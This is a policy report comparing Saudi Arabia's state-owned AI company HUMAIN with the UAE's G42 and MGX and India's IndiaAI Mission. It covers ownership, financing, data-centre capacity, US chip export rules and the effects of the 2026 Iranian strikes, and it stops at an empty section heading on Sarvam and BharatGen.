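# HUMAIN compared with other state-backed AI efforts: the UAE, India and Europe

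## HUMAIN: its owners, its money and what it has built

HUMAIN is an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025. It builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops Arabic language models and sells software that runs on them. Its owners are the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and the oil company Saudi Aramco, both of which the state controls. The United Arab Emirates has made similar investments through the companies G42 and MGX, India through a public programme called the IndiaAI Mission, and European states through public supercomputers and support for local firms.

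A few terms recur in all of these cases. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. People measure it by the number of chips or by the electrical power a data centre draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. *Sovereign AI* is a government-backed effort to control some of the compute, models or data on which a country's AI depends. A *national champion* is a company that a state owns or favours so that it will lead an industry on the country's behalf. An *export licence* is permission from the US government to ship controlled goods, here advanced AI chips, to a foreign buyer. A Gulf company that needs a licence and can't get one may have the land, power and money for a data centre but no chips to put in it.

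Five questions apply to each case:

1. Who owns it and pays for it?
2. Who supplies the chips, and who can stop them?
3. What is running, as against announced?
4. Who uses the compute, and for which models?
5. Which safety rules bind it?

HUMAIN gets most of its chips from the American firms Nvidia and AMD, with the US government's approval. The company's own record is most informative about its ownership, the capacity it has running and its users.

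### Two state owners

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister and chairman of PIF, launched HUMAIN in 2025 and became its chairman. Tareq Amin is its chief executive. PIF's launch release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), described a PIF-owned company that would operate and invest in AI. The US Justice Department's foreign-agent filings include a copy of the release, pasted into an email to someone preparing for President Trump's visit to the kingdom that week. PIF evidently wanted Americans to hear about the company from the first day. Wamda (2025) reported that an earlier state venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, passed to HUMAIN later that year.

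In October 2025 PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would take "a significant minority stake" in HUMAIN and transfer its AI assets to the company. According to *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*, published by Middle East AI News, the main assets were the subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American firm Groq, which Aramco used for inference (running trained models). The deal closed on 1 November 2026, giving Aramco 49% of HUMAIN and PIF 51%.

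In a joint release reprinted in Abdel Azim (2026), *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, the two owners described Aramco's contribution as about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, "in addition to AI, compute, and digital assets". They didn't value those assets or list them, though they probably include the Groq data centre. Without their value, the full price of the stake is unknown. If the cash alone had bought the 49%, HUMAIN would be worth about $5.3 billion ($2.6 billion divided by 0.49), but the other assets raise the implied value by an unknown amount. Even a full figure would be a price agreed between two arms of the Saudi state, which is weak evidence of what an outside investor would pay.

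### The turn to outside money

State capital has largely funded HUMAIN's growth so far, and its managers are now looking for other sources. Amin told a Riyadh conference in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company's shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Amin had begun assembling a team to prepare the listing. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026), published the same month as Hancock's article, noted that HUMAIN had announced neither a definitive timetable nor a size for the offering. Hancock also cited a Bloomberg report that the company wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centres.

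PIF is pushing in this direction. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has been explicit that its companies must draw less on the state. Davis thinks a listing would help HUMAIN borrow more cheaply, because it would bring permanent capital and audited accounts. A 2029 listing would be awkwardly timed, however, because the public would be buying in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still to come. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates gave Hancock a second motive for listing, which is that outside (and perhaps American) shareholders could help HUMAIN keep its access to American chips.

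The money committed so far still comes from the Saudi state. Besides Aramco's cash, it includes financing from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender chaired by the economy minister. In November 2026 Infra agreed to provide $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The financing covers the purchase of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), along with substations and grid connections. It follows a January framework for up to $1.2 billion towards 250 MW of data centres. HUMAIN now draws on more than one state source, but most of the private money is still only planned.

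It is hard to say how much more money HUMAIN needs. Alvarez & Marsal, in a report that Hancock cited, estimated that the whole kingdom's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion in capital by 2030, including $32 billion of debt. That estimate assumes builders deliver only about half of the announced capacity. Aramco's cash and Infra's loans together come to about $3.3 billion. The consultancy advises on this sort of financing, so it has an interest in a large estimate, but a gap that size would explain the hurry.

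HUMAIN has also outlined a $10 billion venture fund for AI companies worldwide, which Amin said could launch at a larger size by the end of 2026. HUMAIN will invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or establishing a workforce in the kingdom. Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". When a start-up chooses the computing option, it spends some of HUMAIN's investment on renting Saudi compute, and the data centre gains a tenant whose contract can support the next loan.

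But if HUMAIN has paid a tenant to come, lenders learn little about whether anyone would choose Saudi compute at the market price. This is a current concern because the war with Iran has damaged commercial data centres elsewhere in the Gulf and may put off long-term customers. The staffing option avoids the problem, since a company can meet the condition by hiring in Riyadh without renting any chips.

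### What is running

Official Saudi figures count data centres of every kind, including ordinary cloud and corporate ones. By that count the kingdom went from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. HUMAIN's goals are for AI capacity alone, and they dwarf the national total:

| HUMAIN's goal | Capacity | Multiple of the kingdom's 467 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, as Hancock reported it in September 2026 | 1.9 GW | about 4 |
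| 2030, in the joint release of November 2026 | 3 GW | about 6.4 |
| 2034 | over 6 GW | about 13 |

PIF and Aramco gave the 3 GW figure in their closing release, and Arab News repeated it a week later. PIF and Aramco did not explain the increase from 1.9 GW. Aramco's assets and plans may account for some of it. The wording also changed from "AI computing capacity" to "AI data centre capacity", which could include power for cooling, but cooling alone would not usually account for an increase of more than 50%.

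Pace is a better test than size. A press-wire article, IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2025 as 440 MW. The whole country therefore added 372 MW in four years, or 93 MW a year. If HUMAIN starts 2027 with little running, it must add about 750 MW a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, eight times the national pace. The older goal of 1.9 GW would need about 475 MW a year, five times that pace. (The article needs some care. It gives the Infra framework as $12 billion, ten times Arab News' figure, and it treats the 467 MW as power actually drawn, where Hancock describes it as capacity.)

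Saudi Arabia may have enough electricity for three gigawatts of data centres. According to the same article, the Saudi grid delivered power at a rate of about 321 terawatt-hours a year in the first half of 2025. Three gigawatts running continuously would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year, or 8% of that. Getting the power to the site is harder. A new data centre needs a grid connection, substations and transformers, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. Infra's decision to finance substations as well as chips is consistent with this.

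There seems to be no public total for the capacity HUMAIN itself operates today. The clearest evidence of working machines dates from September 2026, when AMD, the network-equipment maker Cisco and HUMAIN announced that a system built on AMD's MI355X chips was live in the kingdom. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* described it as a production deployment serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the next step is up to 250 MW from 2027, within a joint venture that aims for up to 1 GW by 2030. Neither article gave the size of the part already working. HUMAIN can't have been running more than 467 MW in early 2026, because that was the national total, and it was presumably running far less, since the total includes everybody else's data centres.

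Behind the live system stands a queue of projects at different stages:

- In August 2026 the contractor Al-Moammar Information Systems told the Saudi stock exchange that HUMAIN had enlarged its award for an AI data centre from 50 to 250 MW, to go up in phases, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) recounted.
- By September HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
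- Later that month HUMAIN picked an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) described the arrangement as "early contractor involvement", which usually means that the builder joins while the design is still open.
- In October it invited bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to double it. The contract is worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

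Adding these figures together would be misleading because some may overlap and they describe different stages, from hiring a contractor for 6 GW to breaking ground on 100 MW. The Riyadh tender puts engineering and construction at about $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 250 MW in the January framework with Infra would cost about $2.5 billion to build, excluding chips. The framework's $1.2 billion would cover less than half of that.

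HUMAIN's dealings with Nvidia are a good illustration of what company announcements can prove. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) sets out the sequence. In May 2025 the plan was up to 500 MW over five years. In November 2025 it was up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs or other AI infrastructure technologies over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States together. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced up to 84 MW, about 27,000 GPUs, of which the first 14 MW would begin to go in before the end of the year. That is less than 5% of the 600,000, and HUMAIN did not state whether it counts towards the earlier targets or comes on top of them. Its announcement also left out the contract value, the customers' names, the financing and exact start dates. (The 84 MW works out at roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, so 600,000 chips would need nearly 1.9 GW.)

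An announcement like this is decent evidence that two companies are talking and want it known, but it can't establish that a buyer has paid, that chips have arrived or that the power is on. Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (October 2025) reported that Aramco had already acquired its stake, when the parties had signed only the non-binding term sheet. A contractor's notice to a stock exchange is more reliable, because a listed company is accountable to a regulator for it. Audited accounts would be more reliable still, and HUMAIN would have to publish them if it listed.

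### Who uses it, and for what

Most of the capacity HUMAIN has linked to a particular user would go to foreign companies. The largest of these users is xAI, the American developer of the Grok models. IT Business Net describes a November 2025 framework that covers 500 MW of power and $3 billion in equity. As with the venture fund's condition, an AI company receives investment and brings demand for Saudi compute. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so any stake HUMAIN bought has probably become a holding in the merged company.

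The smaller deals follow the same pattern. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the 84 MW of Nvidia capacity would serve an unnamed American customer from about June 2027, and 20 MW would go to HUMAIN's own cloud service a month or two later, both subject to final agreements. At Oxagon, the AI cloud provider Nebius may take up to 50 MW, half of the first phase, under what Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* called a preliminary framework agreement. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is also a partner. Its deal, announced in Amazon's release *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) with the standard warning that actual results may differ materially, involves both Nvidia systems and AWS's own AI chips.

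HUMAIN's need for foreign customers complicates the idea of it as a sovereign AI project. PIF and Aramco want it to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI. Rent from foreign customers can pay for data centres that Saudi demand alone might not support, and the machines are in Saudi Arabia, under Saudi law. But Saudi ministries and researchers cannot use a data hall that HUMAIN has leased to an American company for years. Domestic use is harder to estimate. Aramco plans to use HUMAIN's services across its industrial operations, but neither owner has said how many megawatts that will take.

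HUMAIN's best-known model is ALLaM, a large language model built primarily for Arabic. A version with 34 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) powers HUMAIN Chat, a free chat app. The company also sells computers under the name Horizon and a product for businesses called HUMAIN One. In their joint release, PIF and Aramco ranked ALLaM among the world's most powerful multimodal Arabic models (those that handle more than text), but they cited no test results. Their claim covers a narrow class and doesn't compare ALLaM with the leading general-purpose models, many of which also handle Arabic.

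In November 2026 Amin announced that a much larger open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters and supposedly the largest of its kind, would be available in the kingdom in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Anyone may download, run and adapt an open-weight model. Hosting one this large takes a lot of compute but not the ability to train it, so its arrival would be evidence more about HUMAIN's data centres than about its researchers. The same article reports that the company promised to own its entire AI stack, from energy and chips up to models and applications, and to have it "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom". HUMAIN can own the Nvidia and AMD chips it buys, but it does not design or make them.

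## G42 and MGX in the UAE, and American control of chips for the Gulf

In the UAE, two companies divide the work that HUMAIN does alone. G42 builds and operates data centres, and MGX invests in AI companies and infrastructure, much of it abroad. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both. This makes them about as close to the state as HUMAIN, whose chairman is the Saudi crown prince.

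G42 and HUMAIN both plan their data centres around advanced American chips, and the US Commerce Department decides whether the companies get them. G42 has made larger concessions to Washington than HUMAIN has. G42 has had easier access to chips since July 2026, but this lasts only until April 2027.

### One chairman, two companies

G42's shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, and two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Unlike HUMAIN, G42 already has private American shareholders. Tahnoon seems to control G42, which is how Reuters described it in a report published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

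MGX is an investor in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025) reports that MGX has also put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance for a minority stake. MGX is planning a 1.4 GW data centre campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) reports that MGX also has a data centre partnership with the American asset manager BlackRock.

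HUMAIN's planned venture fund will pay companies to bring computing or staff to Saudi Arabia, while MGX has been willing to pay for data centres in other countries. Some of this foreign investment helps G42 in the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's agreement with the UAE as two investments: a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati money for the American sites of Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE is in effect paying for part of its chip access by financing data centres in the United States.

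The division of labour isn't strict. The Commerce Department has promised to look favourably on licence applications for chips and servers that involve MGX in the UAE, so MGX may also come to own hardware there.

### Stargate UAE

G42's largest project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents launched in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion". Within the campus, G42 and its data centre subsidiary Khazna are building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. Reuters put the cost at $30 billion.

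In December 2025 an Emirati executive promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and company disclosures. On 18 November 2026, its page *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still showed no capacity running. Epoch projected 200 MW for December 2026 and the full 1 GW for about January 2028.

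Epoch's latest image dates from November 2025, so its figure of zero may be out of date. The image showed two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch's estimate that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028 may be optimistic, because it assumes eight more buildings of 100 MW each and relies on an image taken before the war with Iran.

HUMAIN has a live system of undisclosed size, while G42 has a much larger site that is nearly ready or newly open. Even when the first phase runs, it will be 4% of the planned campus. The UAE does start from a denser base of ordinary data centres, with about 50 watts of capacity per person against 12 in Saudi Arabia, by an Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Hancock cited. (The UAE has far fewer people, so the national totals are closer than that.)

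As in Saudi Arabia, the main user will be foreign. Epoch expects G42 to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, which is a partner in the project, has claimed that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. His claim is about capacity and leaves open how much of the cluster Emirati users will get.

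### What G42 gave up for its chips

G42's access to American chips grew in steps, starting with a deal with Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 had to end its partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, and with other Chinese technology firms. It removed Huawei's equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. The American and UAE governments backed the terms in a binding agreement.

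In May 2025 the US government considered draft terms that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. In October Washington approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 was still negotiating, and it told the news site Semafor that its "gold-standard" security would keep chips from reaching China (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*).

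The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip exports to G42 and HUMAIN on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the two companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The limit was 35,000 for each company, as Pietsch (2025) made clear in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, although the statement's wording could also mean 35,000 between them. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements and was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the approvals.

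The 35,000 chips for G42 are about a third of its yearly share in the draft terms. They would draw about 110 MW at the roughly 3 kilowatts per chip in HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan, which is a little over half the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. The rest could come through later approvals or Oracle's licences. For HUMAIN, the same number covers the 27,000 chips it announced in October 2026, but its older goal of up to 600,000 would take 18 approvals of this size.

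The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the sale as part of a broader American policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for letting a Gulf company own the chips itself. The October approvals had gone only to American firms operating in the Gulf.

G42 then offered Washington more oversight. Its existing security and compliance controls, called the Regulated Technology Environment, were to govern the new chips, according to *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release reprinted by AAP. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture". This monitoring system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules.

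It is unclear how far the monitoring has progressed. After a joint meeting in March, the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but wrote that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). TNW's headline that Washington already watches the data centres is probably premature.

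The publicly known conditions all concern where the chips go and who uses them. None requires safety testing of the models that run on the chips.

### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, a category for trusted partners, mostly NATO members and other allies, that removes many licence requirements. BIS cited the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States, its own export controls and its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

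*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the BIS rule published in the Federal Register (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts shipments if the final recipient and every end user are on a list. News coverage gave the mistaken impression that A:5 status had freed the UAE to buy chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | Position on advanced AI chips | Expiry |
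|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Exempt | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Exempt | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Exempt | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Needs a licence; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Need a licence unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

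G42's exemption therefore lasts just under nine months, and it ends automatically unless BIS gives notice that it will not. If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply to stay on the list. The Secretary of Commerce would then have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS did not explain how much American ownership would make G42 a US company.

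Saudi Arabia was not in A:5 when the rule came out and still was not in September 2026, according to Hancock. HUMAIN has no exemption like G42's and depends on licences. The UAE's promotion may still encourage Riyadh, because it shows that Washington can evidently make exceptions. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) noted that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which countries coordinate their rules on sensitive goods.

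### An American majority

In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, and that setting up a new company in the United States was another option. G42 declined to comment, and the people who described the talks said nobody had made a final decision.

Mohammed Soliman, who linked HUMAIN's listing to chip access, thinks both firms have the same motive. "Outside capital and a possible American majority are how they keep this valuable access," Soliman told Hancock. If he is right, HUMAIN is bringing in investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

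The reading fits the text of the rule almost word for word for G42, but it is weaker for HUMAIN. Since Soliman spoke, Aramco's purchase has left HUMAIN wholly owned by two arms of the Saudi state. A listing in 2029 might bring in American shareholders, but nothing public suggests that PIF and Aramco would give up control. If Washington wants majority American ownership, a minority float wouldn't be enough. G42 is evidence of this, since BIS put an end date on its exemption even though Microsoft and Silver Lake already hold shares in it.

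A sale to an American owner would probably make G42's exemption harder to withdraw. That matters to lenders to a 5 GW campus, because their loans will run for many years and the present permission runs for months. TNW argued that American ownership is attractive because it "converts a licence into a property right", but that overstates what G42 would gain. An American owner would still be subject to US restrictions on who may use the chips, and the rule offers another route, the application to stay on the list.

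It would also have a drawback for the UAE. Under the US CLOUD Act, American courts can reach records held by companies headquartered in the United States, wherever the servers are. The analysis *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* applies this to users' questions to AI systems. When a ministry asks a model to work through a crisis, for example, it reveals what the government is preparing for. If G42 became an American company, American courts could gain access to its logs of such questions.

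Some members of Congress suspect that private money has already influenced American decisions. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee found that people and entities linked to the UAE, with Tahnoon's backing, invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. They received almost half the company. The report lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including its access to chips. Helberg rejected the implication at the February hearing, arguing that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. The timing doesn't prove a quid pro quo, and no investigation has found improper conduct. HUMAIN also received an identical approval on the same day as G42, which suggests a policy for the whole Gulf, though such a policy wouldn't explain why only the UAE reached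 A:5.

### Chinese customers

American controls long focused on where chips went. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent time on one in another country's data centre. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The rule applies to data centres anywhere that give a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre they know is used this way needs a licence. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get one. BIS will decide case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

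The threshold for a "significant" amount is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch uses as its yardstick, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. That is 0.3% of the 253,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to hold.

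Gulf operators now have several things to do:

- They must find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.
- They must add up what these customers use across all linked data centres, since BIS counts sites that share work over a network as one.
- If they were already serving such customers above the threshold, they need a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days after the rule took effect) to continue. Otherwise they risk losing future chip exports.

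G42's place on the July list does not protect it from the new rule. BIS wrote in the list that it does not override end-use controls, and the new rule is an end-use control. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the export-control system. The UAE could therefore lose its A:5 status because of how its data centres are used.

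HUMAIN's named customers are not Chinese, so it may lose little business today. Resale is a harder problem, because the rule counts indirect access and Nebius, the prospective tenant at Oxagon, rents computing power to others. HUMAIN will need to know something about its customers' customers. A Chinese start-up could also push a data centre over the limit if it took money from HUMAIN's venture fund and promised to do its computing in Saudi Arabia.

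The rule depends on the customer's nationality, and a model's origin doesn't seem to matter. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras to build K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this, even though G42 has cut its ties with Chinese suppliers.

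### Huawei in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has not broken with Huawei as G42 did. Huawei still has a role in the 5G network of the Saudi telecoms operator STC, although Washington has pressed Riyadh about it since 2019. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* raises the question of whether the United States is unwilling to apply equal pressure across the Gulf, or whether its relationship with Saudi Arabia is too large to risk.

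The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's terms bound one AI company, while STC's mobile network is a separate business from HUMAIN. Still, the November 2025 approvals show that Saudi Arabia could keep Huawei in its network and receive as many chips as G42. It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia could also get A:5 status while keeping Huawei. BIS didn't mention Huawei among its reasons for promoting the UAE.

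### The strikes of March 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March drones hit two of Amazon's AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. Hancock described this as the first time a military attack had directly disrupted a major American technology company's data centres. AWS moved customers' work to other regions, and six months later its services in the Gulf were still disrupted.

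G42 gets its chips through American partners, but their involvement also gives Iran a reason to attack the buildings that house them. Iran justified attacks on cloud facilities by citing "their role in supporting military operations". In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

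Some in Washington concluded that AI work should leave the Gulf. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) traces this proposal to the beliefs that the region is too unstable for critical infrastructure and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. Soliman thinks both beliefs need examining and calls the second untrue.

The Emirati authorities seem to agree that they can build under threat of attack. According to Reuters' sources, they will probably replace most of the 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of sites across the country. They are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first phase is to go ahead at the original site, with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

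Whether customers should pay to protect a data centre is a separate question from how to protect it. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Users in the region have reason to stay because nearby servers respond faster and some data must remain in the country. But OpenAI could do much of its other work elsewhere, as AWS's customers did in March, so G42 may have to absorb some of the extra cost to keep its price competitive.

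## Public computing programmes in India and Europe

India and the European Union have no equivalent of HUMAIN or G42. India's government pays part of the bill when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private data centres. European governments jointly fund supercomputers and hope private investors will build much larger sites. They also support private developers such as the French company Mistral. All of these efforts rely on American chips, as the Gulf companies do.

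### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million), or about $1.2 billion. Aramco alone paid more than twice that in cash into HUMAIN. Compute takes 44% of the Indian budget, or ₹4,563 crore, according to *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024).

India's government buys few chips itself. Private companies bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the programme sends approved users to those companies. Ministers told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that bidders in the first round offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed. The programme could therefore start quickly, but at first it mostly gave people cheaper access to machines that India already had.

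The number of GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's pool had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). It seems to have barely changed since. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) still gave "more than 38,000" in August, and in October the government was seeking another 10,000. American firms had supplied all the chips in the pool as of early 2026, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026).

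Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies may apply for GPU time. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the programme, automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one chip for about seven months. A committee reviews larger requests once a month, and successful applicants must start within 30 days or lose their place. Researchers also need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

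### What 1,000 chips cost

The government advertises a price of ₹65 per GPU-hour, which appears to reflect a subsidy. In a second reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), it put the average bid at ₹115 and the state's share at up to 40%, which leaves the user paying at least ₹69. The best chips cost more. An analysis on veda.ng of official documents gives hourly prices of ₹134.10 for an Nvidia H100 rented by the month and ₹323 for the newer B200 rented on demand.

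Suppose a start-up rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. It uses 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours, and the bill divides as follows if the state pays its full 40%:

| Chip | Price per hour | Total | User pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | ₹115 | ₹82.8 million | ₹49.7 million | ₹33.1 million |
| Nvidia H100, monthly rate | ₹134.10 | ₹96.6 million | ₹57.9 million | ₹38.6 million |
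| Nvidia B200, on-demand rate | ₹323 | ₹232.6 million | ₹139.5 million | ₹93.0 million |

At the average price, the user pays about $570,000 for a month's work and the state pays about $380,000. The bids were already 42% below market prices on average, so the user pays roughly a third of the market rate. But $570,000 is still a large sum for a young company, and its request is 144 times the limit for automatic approval.

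### Chips without users

The 38,000 figure counts GPUs that companies have agreed to supply, and by either of two published counts, fewer than half had a subsidised user. According to an Economic Times report that veda.ng cites, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Takshashila, an Indian think tank, put the number in use at 15,114 in February 2026, with just over 300 users, but it may have counted assigned GPUs as GPUs in use.

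In October, an official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, Business Standard, 2026). Two weeks later, the same newspaper reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026).

Both can be true if the pool has the wrong chips or offers them on the wrong terms. People who work with the programme told Akshita Singh (*India's AI compute race*, 2026) that many of the GPUs suit inference better than training large models, and that a seven-day cap on leases makes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) risky. Takshashila blames the approval process and would prefer vouchers that users could spend with any cloud provider that meets open standards.

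The Indian government is likely to encourage providers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. India's public programme would then need foreign customers, as HUMAIN does. The American rule on Chinese customers' remote access would also apply to these providers.

The government will also buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance and allocate it to users as they apply. If it bought every hour at the average price of ₹115, the bill would be about ₹5,000 crore, more than the programme's whole compute budget. Users' payments would recover some of that, and cheaper chips would lower the bill, but taxpayers would bear the risk of chips sitting idle instead of providers.

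The Mission has spent slowly so far. By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the approved budget, according to the parliamentary answer that veda.ng examined. It has promised much more; in May, the *Number of Our Users* page on its portal showed ₹1,326 crore in allocated subsidies.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

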